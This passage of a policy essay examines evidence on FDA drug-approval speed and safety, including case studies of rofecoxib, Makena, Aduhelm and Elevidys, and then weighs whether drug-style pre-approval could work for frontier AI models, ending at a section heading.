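FDA staff know the agency's records best, but they also have an interest in the answer. In the independent Yale cohort of 222 medicines, those approved near their deadlines had about twice as many safety events as the others, so a link between deadlines and safety problems is plausible but unproven. Even if deadlines caused the whole excess in Carpenter's corrected data, they would account for about nine drugs in 12 years.

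*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. This doesn't settle whether drugs became more dangerous overall once reviews got faster, because the mix of drugs was also changing. The average number of priority-review approvals more than doubled after the law, according to the *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*.

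### The December surge

Regulators also seem to hurry when no official deadline is near. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that 18.6% of drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December. An even spread would put 8.3% in each month. Approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and before the Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the West. The researchers concluded that officials were trying to finish pending work before a break.

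Drugs approved in December had about 20% more adverse-event reports than other drugs for the same disease. The difference remained after allowing for market size, and the December drugs were no more novel than the others. Drugs due for a decision in December had no more reports than others, so companies did not seem to be timing their riskiest applications for when reviewers were distracted.

Cohen and colleagues estimated the deaths involved by starting with the 77 drugs approved each December in the US and EU. Drugs approved in other months averaged about 1,200 adverse event reports each, so a 20% excess for the December drugs comes to roughly 18,500 extra reports a year. About 7.6% of American reports involve a death, which gives 1,400 deaths a year, and other assumptions raise the figure to 9,000. The calculation assumes that the drug caused every excess death reported, which individual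 reports cannot establish. On the other hand, most adverse events go unreported.

### Weighing earlier access against added harm

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, compared the benefits and harms of the 1992 law in years of life. They estimated that faster access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 life-years, and that unsafe drugs led to the loss of at most 56,000. For the second figure, which they called an extreme upper bound, they attributed to the law the harm from every drug that companies submitted under it and later withdrew for safety reasons, and assumed that those drugs helped nobody.

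Philipson and colleagues derived the gain in life-years from sales data rather than from a count of patients who lived longer. They estimated the law's economic benefit at $14 billion to $31 billion, then converted this into life-years at what works out to $100,000 each. The dollar total includes $7 billion to $11 billion for drug companies. The consumers' share alone, $7 billion to $20 billion, would be worth 70,000 to 200,000 life-years, still more than the estimated loss.

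The estimate of the loss is more doubtful. For the painkiller rofecoxib, it included 1,349 deaths, taken from adverse-event reports. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues used patient records from a Californian health plan and estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks nationwide. If 44% of these were fatal, even the lower number implies about 38,700 deaths. At 16.2 years lost per death, the figure Philipson's group used, that is 627,000 life-years, twice the highest estimate of the law's benefit.

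Another FDA official objected that Graham's estimate of the deaths came from a mathematical model full of assumptions. It is also unclear whether a slower review would have kept rofecoxib off the market. But the law's net benefit disappears if the law was responsible for somewhere between a fifth and a half of the deaths in the lower estimate, so the conclusion can depend on a single widely used drug.

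### The drug lag

Earlier researchers studied what Americans lost when review became slower and stricter. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) describes how the economist Sam Peltzman studied the 1962 amendments, which required proof that a drug works. Peltzman used market trends from before the law to predict that 41 new drugs a year would have appeared without it. The actual number was 16.

Peltzman also tested whether the law had kept useless drugs out, as intended. If the drugs approved after 1962 were better, they should have held their sales longer as doctors gained experience with them, but they did not. Peltzman concluded that the law cost consumers as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their prescriptions.

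Critics replied that the slowdown had begun months before the law took effect, and that other countries had one too. Companies may also have become more cautious on their own after thalidomide. Peltzman's partial answer was that the number of new drugs in the United States fell by 54% relative to Britain. A further objection is that sales are a poor measure of health benefits, since worthless patent medicines once sold very well.

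Comparisons of approval dates avoid some of these problems. A government audit found that four of five foreign countries approved drugs 6 to 18 months faster than the United States did. In *Therapeutic implications of the drug lag*, Wardell (1974) asked whether Britain had gained or lost medically by adopting new drugs sooner. He later estimated that the British heart drug practolol could save 10,000 American lives a year.

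The best-known estimate for drugs as a whole comes from Gieringer (1985), *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute. Gieringer asked medical experts how much of the fall in deaths from strokes, infections and other diseases was due to new drugs. Their answers implied that by 1977, drugs introduced since 1950 were preventing 50 to 102 deaths a year per 100,000 people. In a country of about 200 million, this means that each of those 27 years of new drugs lowered the annual death toll by a further 3,700 to 7,600 on average. If every drug had arrived a year later, the delay would have added that many deaths each year, or 37,000 to 76,000 per decade.

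This estimate assumes that a drug's benefits begin when the FDA approves it, though Gieringer acknowledged that they often do not. Drugs for high blood pressure provided much of the benefit in the calculation, yet in the early 1960s only about 12% of Americans with the condition had it under control. The share reached 45% after a public education campaign in the 1970s, long after the first of these drugs came on the market. But the estimate omits people whom a drug would have spared a disabling illness, and drugs that companies never developed because approval cost too much.

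Gieringer set these losses against the disasters that the United States had avoided. Thalidomide might have injured 10,000 to 19,000 American babies. Gieringer thought the country was largely lucky, because many animal tests failed to reveal the danger and the FDA might well have approved the drug if the birth defects in Europe had not come to light. But that luck depended on the delay, which gave evidence from abroad time to arrive and would not have helped if every country had waited.

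### The beta-blocker example

Beta-blockers slow the heart and reduce the force of its contractions. The FDA approved its first beta-blocker, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Britain did, and only for limited uses. It extended the approval to high blood pressure in the later 1970s. The agency worried that long-term use might cause cancer and ordered animal studies, according to an article on the economics website Econlib. Critics thought the delay was unjustified because they expected beta-blockers to save at least 10,000 lives a year.

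Estimates of the lives lost to slow review depend mainly on the date from which the delay is counted. In November 1981 the FDA approved another beta-blocker, timolol, for preventing second heart attacks, and estimated that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. The decisive trial had appeared seven months earlier, and a seven-month delay at that rate comes to about 4,000 to 5,800 deaths. But some evidence that beta-blockers prevented second heart attacks existed by 1974, and Gieringer calculated 45,000 to 70,000 deaths by counting from then. The larger estimate makes sense only if the FDA should have acted on evidence much weaker than the trial.

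It also assumes that doctors would have prescribed the drug. Propranolol was already on sale, and doctors could lawfully have given it to heart attack patients, but many were reluctant to use drugs in ways the FDA had not approved. Nearly two decades after timolol's approval, UCSF (2000) described research showing that wider use of beta-blockers after heart attacks could still save thousands of lives.

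Not all beta-blockers were safe. Gieringer's own table of drug disasters lists practolol, the drug that was supposed to save 10,000 Americans a year, with about 1,000 claims of injury in Britain between 1969 and 1975.

### The argument against an FDA for AI

In 2026, after a White House adviser suggested that advanced models should be "proven safe" like drugs, opponents cited this history. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), from the technology policy writer Neil Chilson's newsletter, opens with the example of beta-blockers and argues that people who die waiting for a treatment fill an "invisible graveyard". In its account, officials are too cautious because the public blames them when an approved drug causes harm but seldom when a good one arrives late. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* had earlier made a similar argument, that if a drug will start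 saving lives once it is approved, people died while it was under review.

The essay argues that delay could do even more harm in AI, because one general-purpose model can help with many tasks, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and computer security. It notes that new drugs typically take 10 to 15 years to develop, whereas many AI models are released and retired within 10 to 15 months. Most of the time for drugs is spent on research and trials, but even a ten-month review would use up much of a model's useful life. The essay argues for voluntary testing, common standards and a rapid response to specific threats instead. It also raises the constitutional objection that requiring permission to release a system that generates speech may amount to censorship in advance.

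Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance predicts in *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that officials would block useful AI on a hunch that it might one day give bad information. As evidence that the FDA is too cautious, Marchand says it approves about as many drugs as it did ten years ago even though companies are testing more. That could equally mean that more of the drugs being tested are poor.

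The claim about blame is only partly right. Cohen and colleagues found that officials hurried to approve drugs, and suggested this was because the FDA publicises its approvals, while companies and patients protest against rejections. A drug's harms may take years to appear. AI developers could put similar pressure on a regulator, although the future users of an unreleased model are less organised than patients with a fatal disease.

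There is better support for the claim that approval favours large, established firms, which can afford lawyers and long delays. Carpenter's model of approval predicts faster decisions for companies the regulator knows well. Generic drugs are further evidence, because their active ingredients have already passed the FDA's tests. Mulligan reports that the median generic took 42 months to win approval in 2015. A brand's first generic competitor typically charged only 6% less than the brand, but with three competitors the discount was 56%. Slow approval of the second and third competitors therefore protected the companies already selling the drug.

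### What approval adds

Estimates of lives lost to delay are based on drugs that turned out to work, but regulators have to decide before they know which drugs will. About 90% of the drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If companies could sell every drug from its first trial, patients would get each good drug years earlier, along with about nine that would later fail or be abandoned. How much people lose when an AI model is delayed also depends on whether it is as useful and safe as its developer expects, and on how much better it is than the models they can already use.

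Requiring approval also produces information that might not otherwise exist. Companies run large controlled trials because they cannot sell a drug without them, and doctors use the results to decide which drugs to prescribe and at what dose. The AI Now Institute regards this as the FDA's main lesson for AI, where outsiders know little about how companies build and test their models.

Trust in that information can increase demand. A doctor who cannot tell good new drugs from bad ones has reason to avoid them all. Even Gieringer, who wanted to replace mandatory approval with warnings and let patients choose, accepted that careful review might help a drug reach more people once it was on sale. It is unclear whether hospitals or banks would adopt a government-approved AI model faster, since many already use models that no regulator has reviewed.

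### What changes in speed leave out

The studies of deadlines and December approvals compare drugs that had all been through clinical trials, so they can show the value of giving reviewers a few more weeks with the data but not the value of requiring the data. The 1962 law provides more direct evidence about that requirement, but thalidomide had alarmed doctors and companies just before the law passed, so the effects of the law and the scare are hard to separate.

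Most of these studies also measure only harm. Cohen and colleagues could not observe how many patients the December drugs had helped, and they accept that hasty approval might do good if regulators are usually too strict. Calculated thresholds for the deadliest cancers suggest that they are. A study of review times also cannot count the drugs that never reached a reviewer, including good ones that companies didn't develop because approval was too expensive and bad ones they dropped because they expected the FDA to refuse them.

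## Four medicines whose problems emerged after approval

Averages across many drugs don't show what the company and the FDA knew about each one, when they knew it, and what they could have done about it. Trial papers, FDA files and a congressional investigation make it possible to trace the decisions by date for four medicines: the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx), Makena for preventing preterm birth, the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm and the gene therapy Elevidys.

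### Rofecoxib, 1999 to 2004

Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. Merck designed rofecoxib to reduce this risk by blocking COX-2, an enzyme involved in inflammation, while sparing a related enzyme that protects the stomach. The FDA approved the drug in May 1999. By then, about 5,000 patients had taken it in trials, mostly for months rather than years, without a clear excess of heart attacks.

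In March 2000 Merck received the first results of VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Half took naproxen and half took rofecoxib at twice the recommended dose for long-term use. The trial's purpose was to show that rofecoxib was easier on the stomach, and it did. Primary Care Notebook's *VIGOR study* gives the overall rates for the gut and for clotting, and the trial paper adds the rate of severe gut events:

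| Events per 100 patients per year | Rofecoxib | Naproxen |
|---|---|---|
| All confirmed stomach and gut events | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| Severe gut events, such as major bleeding | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Serious clotting events, such as heart attacks | 1.67 | 0.70 |

For every 100 patients treated for a year, the rofecoxib group had about 0.8 fewer severe gut events but about one more serious clotting event, so the drug no longer had an advantage on the outcomes most likely to kill or disable people.

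Because VIGOR had no placebo group, its results could mean either that rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or that naproxen was preventing them. Bombardier and Weaver (2000), in *Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen in Patients with Rheumatoid Arthritis*, favoured the second explanation and described heart attacks as less common on naproxen. This was biologically plausible because naproxen, like aspirin, makes platelets less likely to clump. But to account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 58% of serious clotting events (1 − 0.70/1.67), while aspirin prevents about a quarter of them in high-risk patients.

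The difference in heart attacks alone was even harder to explain this way. There were 20 in the rofecoxib group and four in the naproxen group, so naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of them. The paper counted only 17 on rofecoxib. In 2005 the journal's editors published an expression of concern about the three missing cases, and the researchers replied that they had occurred after the cut-off date for the analysis. The FDA had known about all 20 since late 2000.

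The FDA's outside advisers discussed VIGOR in February 2001 and wanted doctors to be told about the heart findings. In September the agency reprimanded Merck for playing down those findings in its promotion. The label did not change until April 2002, 14 months after the advisers met, because the FDA had to negotiate the wording with Merck before the 2007 law. The agency also could not order a safety trial, and Merck never completed one designed mainly to settle whether the drug caused heart attacks.

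The answer came from APPROVe, a trial of whether rofecoxib could stop adenomas (growths) from returning in the bowel. It compared an ordinary dose of the drug with a placebo in 2,587 people over a planned three years. Because the comparison drug was not naproxen, a protective effect of naproxen could not explain a difference between the groups. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported serious clotting events in 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patients per year, a ratio of 1.92 with a 95% confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.11.

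The trial's safety monitors recommended stopping it two months before its planned end, according to HCPLive. Merck took rofecoxib off the market worldwide on 30 September 2004, about a week after learning of the result. NEJM Clinician notes that the drug did reduce the number of patients whose adenomas returned, so the trial succeeded on its original question.

Merck emphasised that the extra risk had appeared only after 18 months of treatment, which would have meant that most short-term users faced no added risk. The journal later published a correction removing that statement because of an error in the statistical test. A longer follow-up, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), included events after patients had stopped treatment, bringing the totals to 59 in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group.

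At APPROVe's rates, a million people taking rofecoxib for a year would have about 7,200 extra serious clotting events. At that rate, it would take 12 to 19 million patient-years of use to cause the 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease that Graham estimated. That seems high for a drug that about 20 million Americans took, many of them briefly. But many patients had weaker hearts than APPROVe's volunteers, and some took the higher dose, so the estimate is not absurd. Even a third of it would be about 29,000 to 47,000 extra cases.

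The trials before approval were too small and too short to detect a modest increase in a common illness. That was hard to avoid, and the VIGOR trial largely filled that gap within a year. The more harmful failure was that nobody had both the power and the will to order a decisive trial in 2000. Such a trial need not have been enormous, since APPROVe detected the harm with fewer than 2,600 people.

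### Makena, 2011 to 2023

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a baby too early. The FDA gave it accelerated approval on 3 February 2011, based on one trial of 463 women. In that trial, 37% of the women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. The trial was not designed to test whether fewer babies died or fell ill, and it did not show that they did. The FDA accepted preterm birth as a stand-in for the babies' health and required a larger trial, PROLONG, to confirm the benefit.

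PROLONG had started enrolling in 2009, before the approval, so the 2022 law's provision for starting confirmatory trials early would have made little difference. After approval, American women could get the injections from their doctors, and most of the trial's participants came from other countries, especially Russia and Ukraine. The company announced the results in March 2019, eight years after the drug went on sale.

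The trial had 1,708 participants and found no benefit. About 11% of women in each group gave birth before 35 weeks. Serious illness or death affected 5.6% of babies in the Makena group and 5.0% in the placebo group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rate of birth before 37 weeks, the measure on which the approval had been based, was 23% on Makena and 22% on placebo.

The larger trial found no effect of Makena on preterm birth, so preterm birth may still be a good surrogate for a baby's health. The most likely explanation for the difference between the trials is that the first one's result was partly luck. More than half of its placebo group gave birth early, which is a high rate even for women with a previous preterm birth. A second trial before approval would probably have exposed the problem, and the FDA no longer expects one for most drugs.

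It took another four years to remove the drug:

| Step | Date | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Company announces PROLONG results | March 2019 | – |
| FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal | 5 October 2020 | 19 |
| FDA grants the company a hearing | 18 August 2021 | 10 |
| Hearing takes place | 17–19 October 2022 | 14 |
| FDA withdraws approval | 6 April 2023 | 6 |

The first delay, of 19 months, came before any formal procedure began. An advisory committee had met in October 2019 and split nine to seven in favour of withdrawal, which gave the agency little protection from political criticism. The company's request for a hearing and the preparations for it took the next two years. Celia Witten, a senior official from a different FDA centre, ran the hearing. Her *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023) describes disputes over documents,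 the selection of experts and the wording of questions. The 2022 law simplified the procedure, but not for cases already in progress.

At the hearing, Makena's owner, Covis, accepted that PROLONG had not confirmed a benefit for babies. It argued that the trial had enrolled women at lower risk, that doctors in Russia and Ukraine might have misjudged the length of earlier pregnancies, and that only 2% of participants had a short cervix, a sign of higher risk. It also pointed to an apparent benefit in a subgroup of 87 women, on a measure it had chosen after seeing the data. FDA scientists searched both trials for any group of patients in whom the drug worked better and found none. When they applied one of the company's subgroup analyses to the first trial, they did not find the same pattern.

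The advisers voted 15 to 0 that PROLONG had not verified a benefit. They voted 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show the drug to be effective, and 14 to 1 against leaving it on sale during another trial. Several stressed that nobody had proved the drug ineffective either.

Covis had warned that a new trial would be harder to run if Makena came off the market. One adviser agreed, expecting women to distrust a withdrawn drug. The patient representative disagreed, saying that if the drug were on sale, she would find a way to get it rather than risk a placebo. PROLONG's difficulty in recruiting American women supports her view.

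On 6 April 2023 the FDA (2023) withdrew Makena and eight generic versions, effective the same day. *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* (Craven, 2023) reports that Commissioner Robert Califf called the lack of an effective treatment tragic but based the decision on the balance of benefits and risks. The known risks included blood clots and allergic reactions. Fortune (2023) described this as the first time the agency had forced a drug with an early approval off the market; bevacizumab had lost only one of its uses.

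The requirement for a confirmatory trial eventually produced a large and reliable one, which the company might never have paid for otherwise, but the drug was sold for twelve years.

### Aduhelm, 2021 to 2024

The trouble with Aduhelm (aducanumab) was visible before the FDA approved it. The drug is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 after an independent committee concluded that they would probably fail. More data then came in from patients who had stayed in the trials until the end. In one trial, patients on the high dose had declined about 22% more slowly than those on placebo, but in the other they had done no better.

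Choosing the better of two trials once the results are known nearly doubles a useless drug's chance of passing, from 2.5% to 4.9% (1 − 0.975²). Biogen and the FDA found reasons to trust the positive trial more, including the higher doses that some later participants received, but only after seeing the results, and the FDA's statisticians were not convinced.

The fullest account of what happened next is the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees' *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022). The committees' staff examined more than 500,000 pages from Biogen and the FDA. Their chronology begins in May 2019, when Biogen's head of research spoke to the director of the FDA's neuroscience office at a conference. In June the FDA proposed that it and Biogen analyse the data together. Over the next year they had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges. The total is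 unknown because the FDA did not keep a clear record.

The FDA and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing document for the agency's outside advisers. At one point, FDA staff asked Biogen to move an FDA-drafted paragraph into the company's section. When the advisers met on 6 November 2020, none of the 11 voted to recommend approval.

The sequence in 2021 was quick:

- On 7 April, a council of senior FDA officials reacted unfavourably to the case for traditional approval, which the agency had been considering for nine months.
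- On 28 April, the FDA told Biogen that it would consider accelerated approval instead, using the removal of amyloid as a surrogate endpoint.
- On 7 June, it approved the drug for everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had included only people in the early stages. Nobody had asked the advisers about accelerated approval, and three of them resigned.
- In July, after public criticism, the FDA narrowed the label to patients like those in the trials.

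Biogen's staff had worried about the broad label too, because they had no evidence on safety or benefit in later stages of the disease, but company documents recorded "NO plan to push back" on it. The FDA gave the company until August 2029 to complete a confirmatory trial and until February 2030 to report the results. Biogen had set a price of $56,000 a year and estimated that annual sales could peak at $18 billion, so it could have earned a great deal before anyone knew whether the drug worked.

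An internal FDA review was less critical than the congressional staff. It found no evidence that the agency's early contacts with Biogen were improper, and noted that the FDA often gives extra help to companies working on diseases without good treatments. But it agreed that the collaboration had gone beyond the norm in some respects and that the joint briefing document was a mistake given how strongly FDA offices disagreed. The documents show that the FDA and Biogen worked unusually closely and that the legal route to approval changed late, but not that officials approved a drug they thought was useless.

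Insurers and hospitals, not the FDA, stopped Aduhelm. Several major medical centres declined to give it to patients, and the Department of Veterans Affairs left it off its list of drugs. Biogen halved the price but earned only $3 million from the drug in 2021. Biogen had expected Medicare to cover more than 85% of the target patients, but in April 2022 Medicare decided to pay only for those in approved studies. Biogen dismantled most of its sales operation the following month.

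In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would give up the drug and end the confirmatory trial early, for commercial reasons. Supplies for existing patients ended that November. The trial ended without establishing whether the drug benefited patients, and the FDA never had to decide whether to withdraw the approval.

Amyloid has turned out to be a better surrogate than many critics expected. In 2022 a trial of 1,795 people found that lecanemab, another antibody that removes amyloid, modestly slowed the disease, and the FDA later gave it traditional approval. The scientists who argued for Aduhelm may therefore have been partly right about the biology. But lecanemab's approval rests on a successful trial, which Aduhelm never had. The uncertainty about Aduhelm's benefit mattered because about four in ten patients on the full dose had swelling or small bleeds in the brain, mostly without symptoms.

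### Elevidys since 2023

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy made by Sarepta, which also makes eteplirsen. A single infusion uses a modified virus to carry a gene for a shortened form of dystrophin into muscle cells. Unlike the other three medicines, it cannot be stopped once given, so a withdrawal protects only patients who have not yet been treated.

FDA reviewers opposed approval in 2023. They doubted that the amount of shortened dystrophin in a boy's muscles predicted how well he would move, and an earlier randomised trial had missed its main goal. The outside advisers voted eight to six in favour. Peter Marks, who led the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies, overruled the reviewers, and in June the agency granted accelerated approval for boys aged four and five who could still walk.

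The confirmatory trial, EMBARK, reported promptly, four months later. It followed 125 boys for a year and scored their movement on a 34-point scale. Boys on Elevidys gained 2.6 points and those on placebo gained 1.9, a difference that chance could explain. Some secondary measures, such as the time a boy took to stand up from the floor, favoured the treatment.

Despite the failed trial, Marks expanded the approval in June 2024, again against his reviewers' advice. According to Muscular Dystrophy News' *New analysis tracks Elevidys outcomes 3 years after treatment*, the drug received full approval for patients aged four and over who could walk, and conditional approval for those who could not. Only a handful of boys in the second group had taken part in trials. Boys who cannot walk are usually older and heavier, and because the dose depends on weight, they receive more of the virus.

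In March 2025 Sarepta disclosed that a teenager who could not walk had died of acute liver failure after treatment with Elevidys. In June it disclosed a second such death and stopped shipping the drug for patients who could not walk. The FDA (2025) announced an investigation on 24 June. Both boys had been hospitalized within two months of the infusion. Doctors think an immune reaction to the virus causes the liver injury.

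On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. The company had revealed a third death from liver failure, that of a man in a trial of a different gene therapy that used the same virus. Sarepta refused at first because it saw no new danger for patients who could walk, but it agreed three days later. On 28 July, after a full halt of about a week, the FDA recommended that shipments resume for those patients.

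The FDA made the restrictions permanent on 14 November 2025. It removed the approval for patients who cannot walk and added a boxed warning about fatal liver failure. It had requested the warning in July, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *FDA Approves New Safety Warning and Revised Indication for ELEVIDYS* (2025). Doctors should now test patients' liver function every week for at least three months, and patients should stay near a suitable hospital for two months. Sarepta must follow about 200 treated patients for at least a year. Even if none of them suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

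To regain the patients it lost, Sarepta is testing whether sirolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, can protect the liver. Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *Sarepta Announces Initiation of Screening and Enrollment for ENDEAVOR Cohort 8* (2026) puts the planned size of the study at about 25 people. Even if none of them had liver failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate of liver failure would be about 11%, which would rule out very little. The FDA would have to rely on milder signs of liver injury, such as liver enzyme levels, to judge whether sirolimus helps. In January the company expected data by late 2026, according to Clinical Trials Arena. By August it expected the full results in early 2027.

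The evidence of benefit has become more favourable but not much firmer. In January 2026 Sarepta Therapeutics (2026) announced that boys from EMBARK had declined more slowly over three years than similar untreated boys. The placebo group had received Elevidys after the first year, so the company had to use a comparison group from outside the trial, weighted to match on age, height, steroid use and starting ability. Weighting cannot adjust for things nobody recorded, such as the quality of a boy's physiotherapy. Families who know their son was treated may also encourage him to try harder in the tests.

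Sarepta's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 34% lower than a year earlier, which the company attributed mainly to lower sales of Elevidys under the narrower label. It had lost most of its market value in two years, according to *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (Fidler, 2026). These losses give other companies a reason to take liver safety seriously before they seek a broader approval.

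The reviewers had objected mainly that Elevidys might not work, but the boys died of a side effect already on the label. Following the reviewers' advice would have prevented the deaths, though they had not predicted them. For the patients who could not walk, the small size of the trials was as much to blame as the pressure to approve.

### What made the response fast or slow

The interval between the first strong evidence of a problem and the step that ended most of the exposure varied widely:

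| Medicine | First strong evidence | Step that ended most use | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rofecoxib | VIGOR, March 2000 | Merck withdraws it, September 2004 | 4.5 years |
| Makena | PROLONG, March 2019 | FDA withdraws it, April 2023 | 4 years |
| Aduhelm | Before approval | Medicare limits payment, April 2022 | 10 months from approval |
| Elevidys, patients who cannot walk | First death, March 2025 | Sarepta stops shipments, June 2025 | 3 months |

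Liver failure in two boys soon after an infusion was enough to stop shipments of Elevidys, but thousands of heart attacks among middle-aged people with arthritis did not reveal rofecoxib's danger. A drug's failure to work is even harder to notice. A woman who carries her baby to term after taking Makena can reasonably credit the injections, as some patients did at the hearing.

The FDA's formal power to withdraw a drug decided only one of the four cases, and that case was among the slowest to resolve. The other three depended on a company's decision or an insurer's refusal to pay. Companies gave in when keeping a drug on the market risked lawsuits, lost trust or a public fight with the agency. Covis had less reason to give in because it could keep selling its drug during the proceedings.

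A failed trial also does not always end a drug's approval. Sarepta's two drugs that failed to beat a placebo in November 2025 are still on sale, and in 2026 the FDA agreed to review the company's request to convert them to traditional approval. The request relies partly on data from ordinary medical practice.

### Cases chosen because they went wrong

These four medicines are famous because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often approval fails or which warning signs are reliable. Few new medicines leave the market for safety reasons.

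FDA officials overrode the doubts of their own experts on both Aduhelm and Elevidys, but these two cases do not show that officials should never do so. Suppose that reviewers object to 20 out of 200 approvals, and that four of those 20 drugs later fail, along with 18 of the other 180. The disputed drugs then fail twice as often as the others (20% versus 10%), but 16 of the 20 turn out well. Anyone who studied only the four disputed failures would find that the reviewers had been right every time. To measure the value of an objection, researchers would have to follow every disputed approval, including the successful ones that nobody investigates.

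Hindsight also makes the early evidence look clearer than it was. The naproxen explanation for VIGOR fit the data poorly, but many capable doctors accepted it, and in other trials surprising differences in secondary results have often turned out to be chance. Makena's first trial produced an impressive result that a later trial did not confirm. A regulator that acted on every signal as strong as VIGOR's would have removed some harmless drugs, and we can't tell how many from the rofecoxib case alone.

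The surviving records are also uneven. Lawsuits made Merck's internal documents public, and Congress obtained Biogen's. A drug that slightly raises the risk of a common illness and is never tested in a large trial leaves no such record, and its harms may still be undiscovered.

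## Which conditions for drug-style approval frontier AI meets

The FDA made some poor decisions about rofecoxib, Makena, Aduhelm and Elevidys, but it always knew which product it was judging and which company made it. A regulator of frontier AI could not take even that for granted. Carpenter and Ezell set out what approval regulation assumes about an industry, based on medicines, and then checked frontier AI against the list:

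| Condition | How medicines meet it |
|---|---|
| An identifiable product | The law regulates a particular molecule |
| Identifiable companies | Development is expensive and companies need patents, so regulators know who they are |
| Tests that measure known risks | Researchers know most of what can go wrong and can estimate how likely it is |
| Visible testing | Companies register a drug before human trials, and hospitals, funders and outside scientists also see the trials |
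| Visible development and sale | Insurers, doctors and drug enforcement agencies make it hard to sell an unapproved medicine unnoticed |
| A manageable industry | Few companies work on any one disease, and the medical professions have their own standards |

Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles to drug-style approval for AI are enforcing the rules and the lack of established signs of catastrophic risk. They leave open the possibility of approval because new policies or changes in the industry could supply the missing conditions. Their comparison of institutions can show where a regulator would struggle, but not how much harm the regulator would prevent.

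### When a change makes a new product

An AI model can change after approval, whereas a drug keeps the same molecule that was tested in its trials. The developer or a customer may fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of examples). Customers also build "scaffolding" around models, such as software that lets a model browse the web or attempt a task many times and keep the best result. Either change can give a model new abilities or weaken its safeguards, so a regulator would have to decide which changes need a new approval, and whether a new model that is nearly identical to an approved one counts as new.

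How a regulator defines the product determines which evidence it can combine. Suppose a developer releases ten versions of a model in a year and tests each on 3,000 independent prompts without a dangerous answer. If the versions behave alike, the regulator can pool all 30,000 results and use the rule of three to estimate that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Otherwise, it has only 3,000 results for each version and can estimate only that each version's rate is below 1 in 1,000.

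*Certified Safe* proposes certifying the model itself, not the products people build on it. A developer that fine-tunes a certified model to fix a security problem would notify the regulator and repeat a sample of the original tests while the model stays in use. The regulator and developer would also retest the model periodically with the latest scaffolding. These retests deal reasonably well with changes the developer makes, but customers who modify a model often lack the expertise, money and inside information to test it properly.

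### How many developers there are

Frontier AI comes closer to meeting the condition that the companies to be regulated are identifiable. Training a leading model already cost more than $100 million in 2024, so few organisations could do it, and the public knew who they were. Regulation would make these companies even easier to supervise. Drug companies and banks have compliance departments that keep records in a form their regulators can use, and by 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to create teams with a similar role.

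The number of developers could grow quickly if training became cheaper. *Certified Safe* would review only models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold it takes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, and a regulator can check it, but it is a poor long-term measure of what a model can do. Gopher, the best model of 2021, had 280 billion parameters. By late 2023, a model with 7 billion parameters had beaten it on a widely used test of knowledge.

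Suppose the computing power needed for some dangerous ability halves every year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, and a developer could then produce it while staying under the threshold for review. The regulator could lower the threshold, but the rules would then cover many harmless models and many smaller companies that cannot afford the paperwork. *Certified Safe* describes this as one of the hardest problems for its scheme.

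### Harms without known probabilities

Unlike a drug reviewer, the reviewer of a frontier model may be able to identify a possible harm but not estimate how likely it is. Carpenter and Ezell call this Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, and add that AI may also cause harms nobody has thought of yet.

Suppose a model gives some help with designing a pathogen, and an attack would kill a million people. If the model raises the annual chance of an attack by one in a million, the expected harm is one death a year. If it raises the chance by one in a thousand, the expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year. Experts whose estimates differ this much could use the same test results to argue for approval or refusal.

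Developers look for unknown dangers by red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to make it misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators use on banks and other financial firms. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices, because testers tend to study scenarios they can already imagine. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against the opposite mistake of imposing the strictest rules whenever someone can describe a catastrophe. They think a regulator should consider how people would respond to the danger as well. Evidence from deployed models is still needed to determine how well today's evaluations predict harm in use.

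### What a regulator can see

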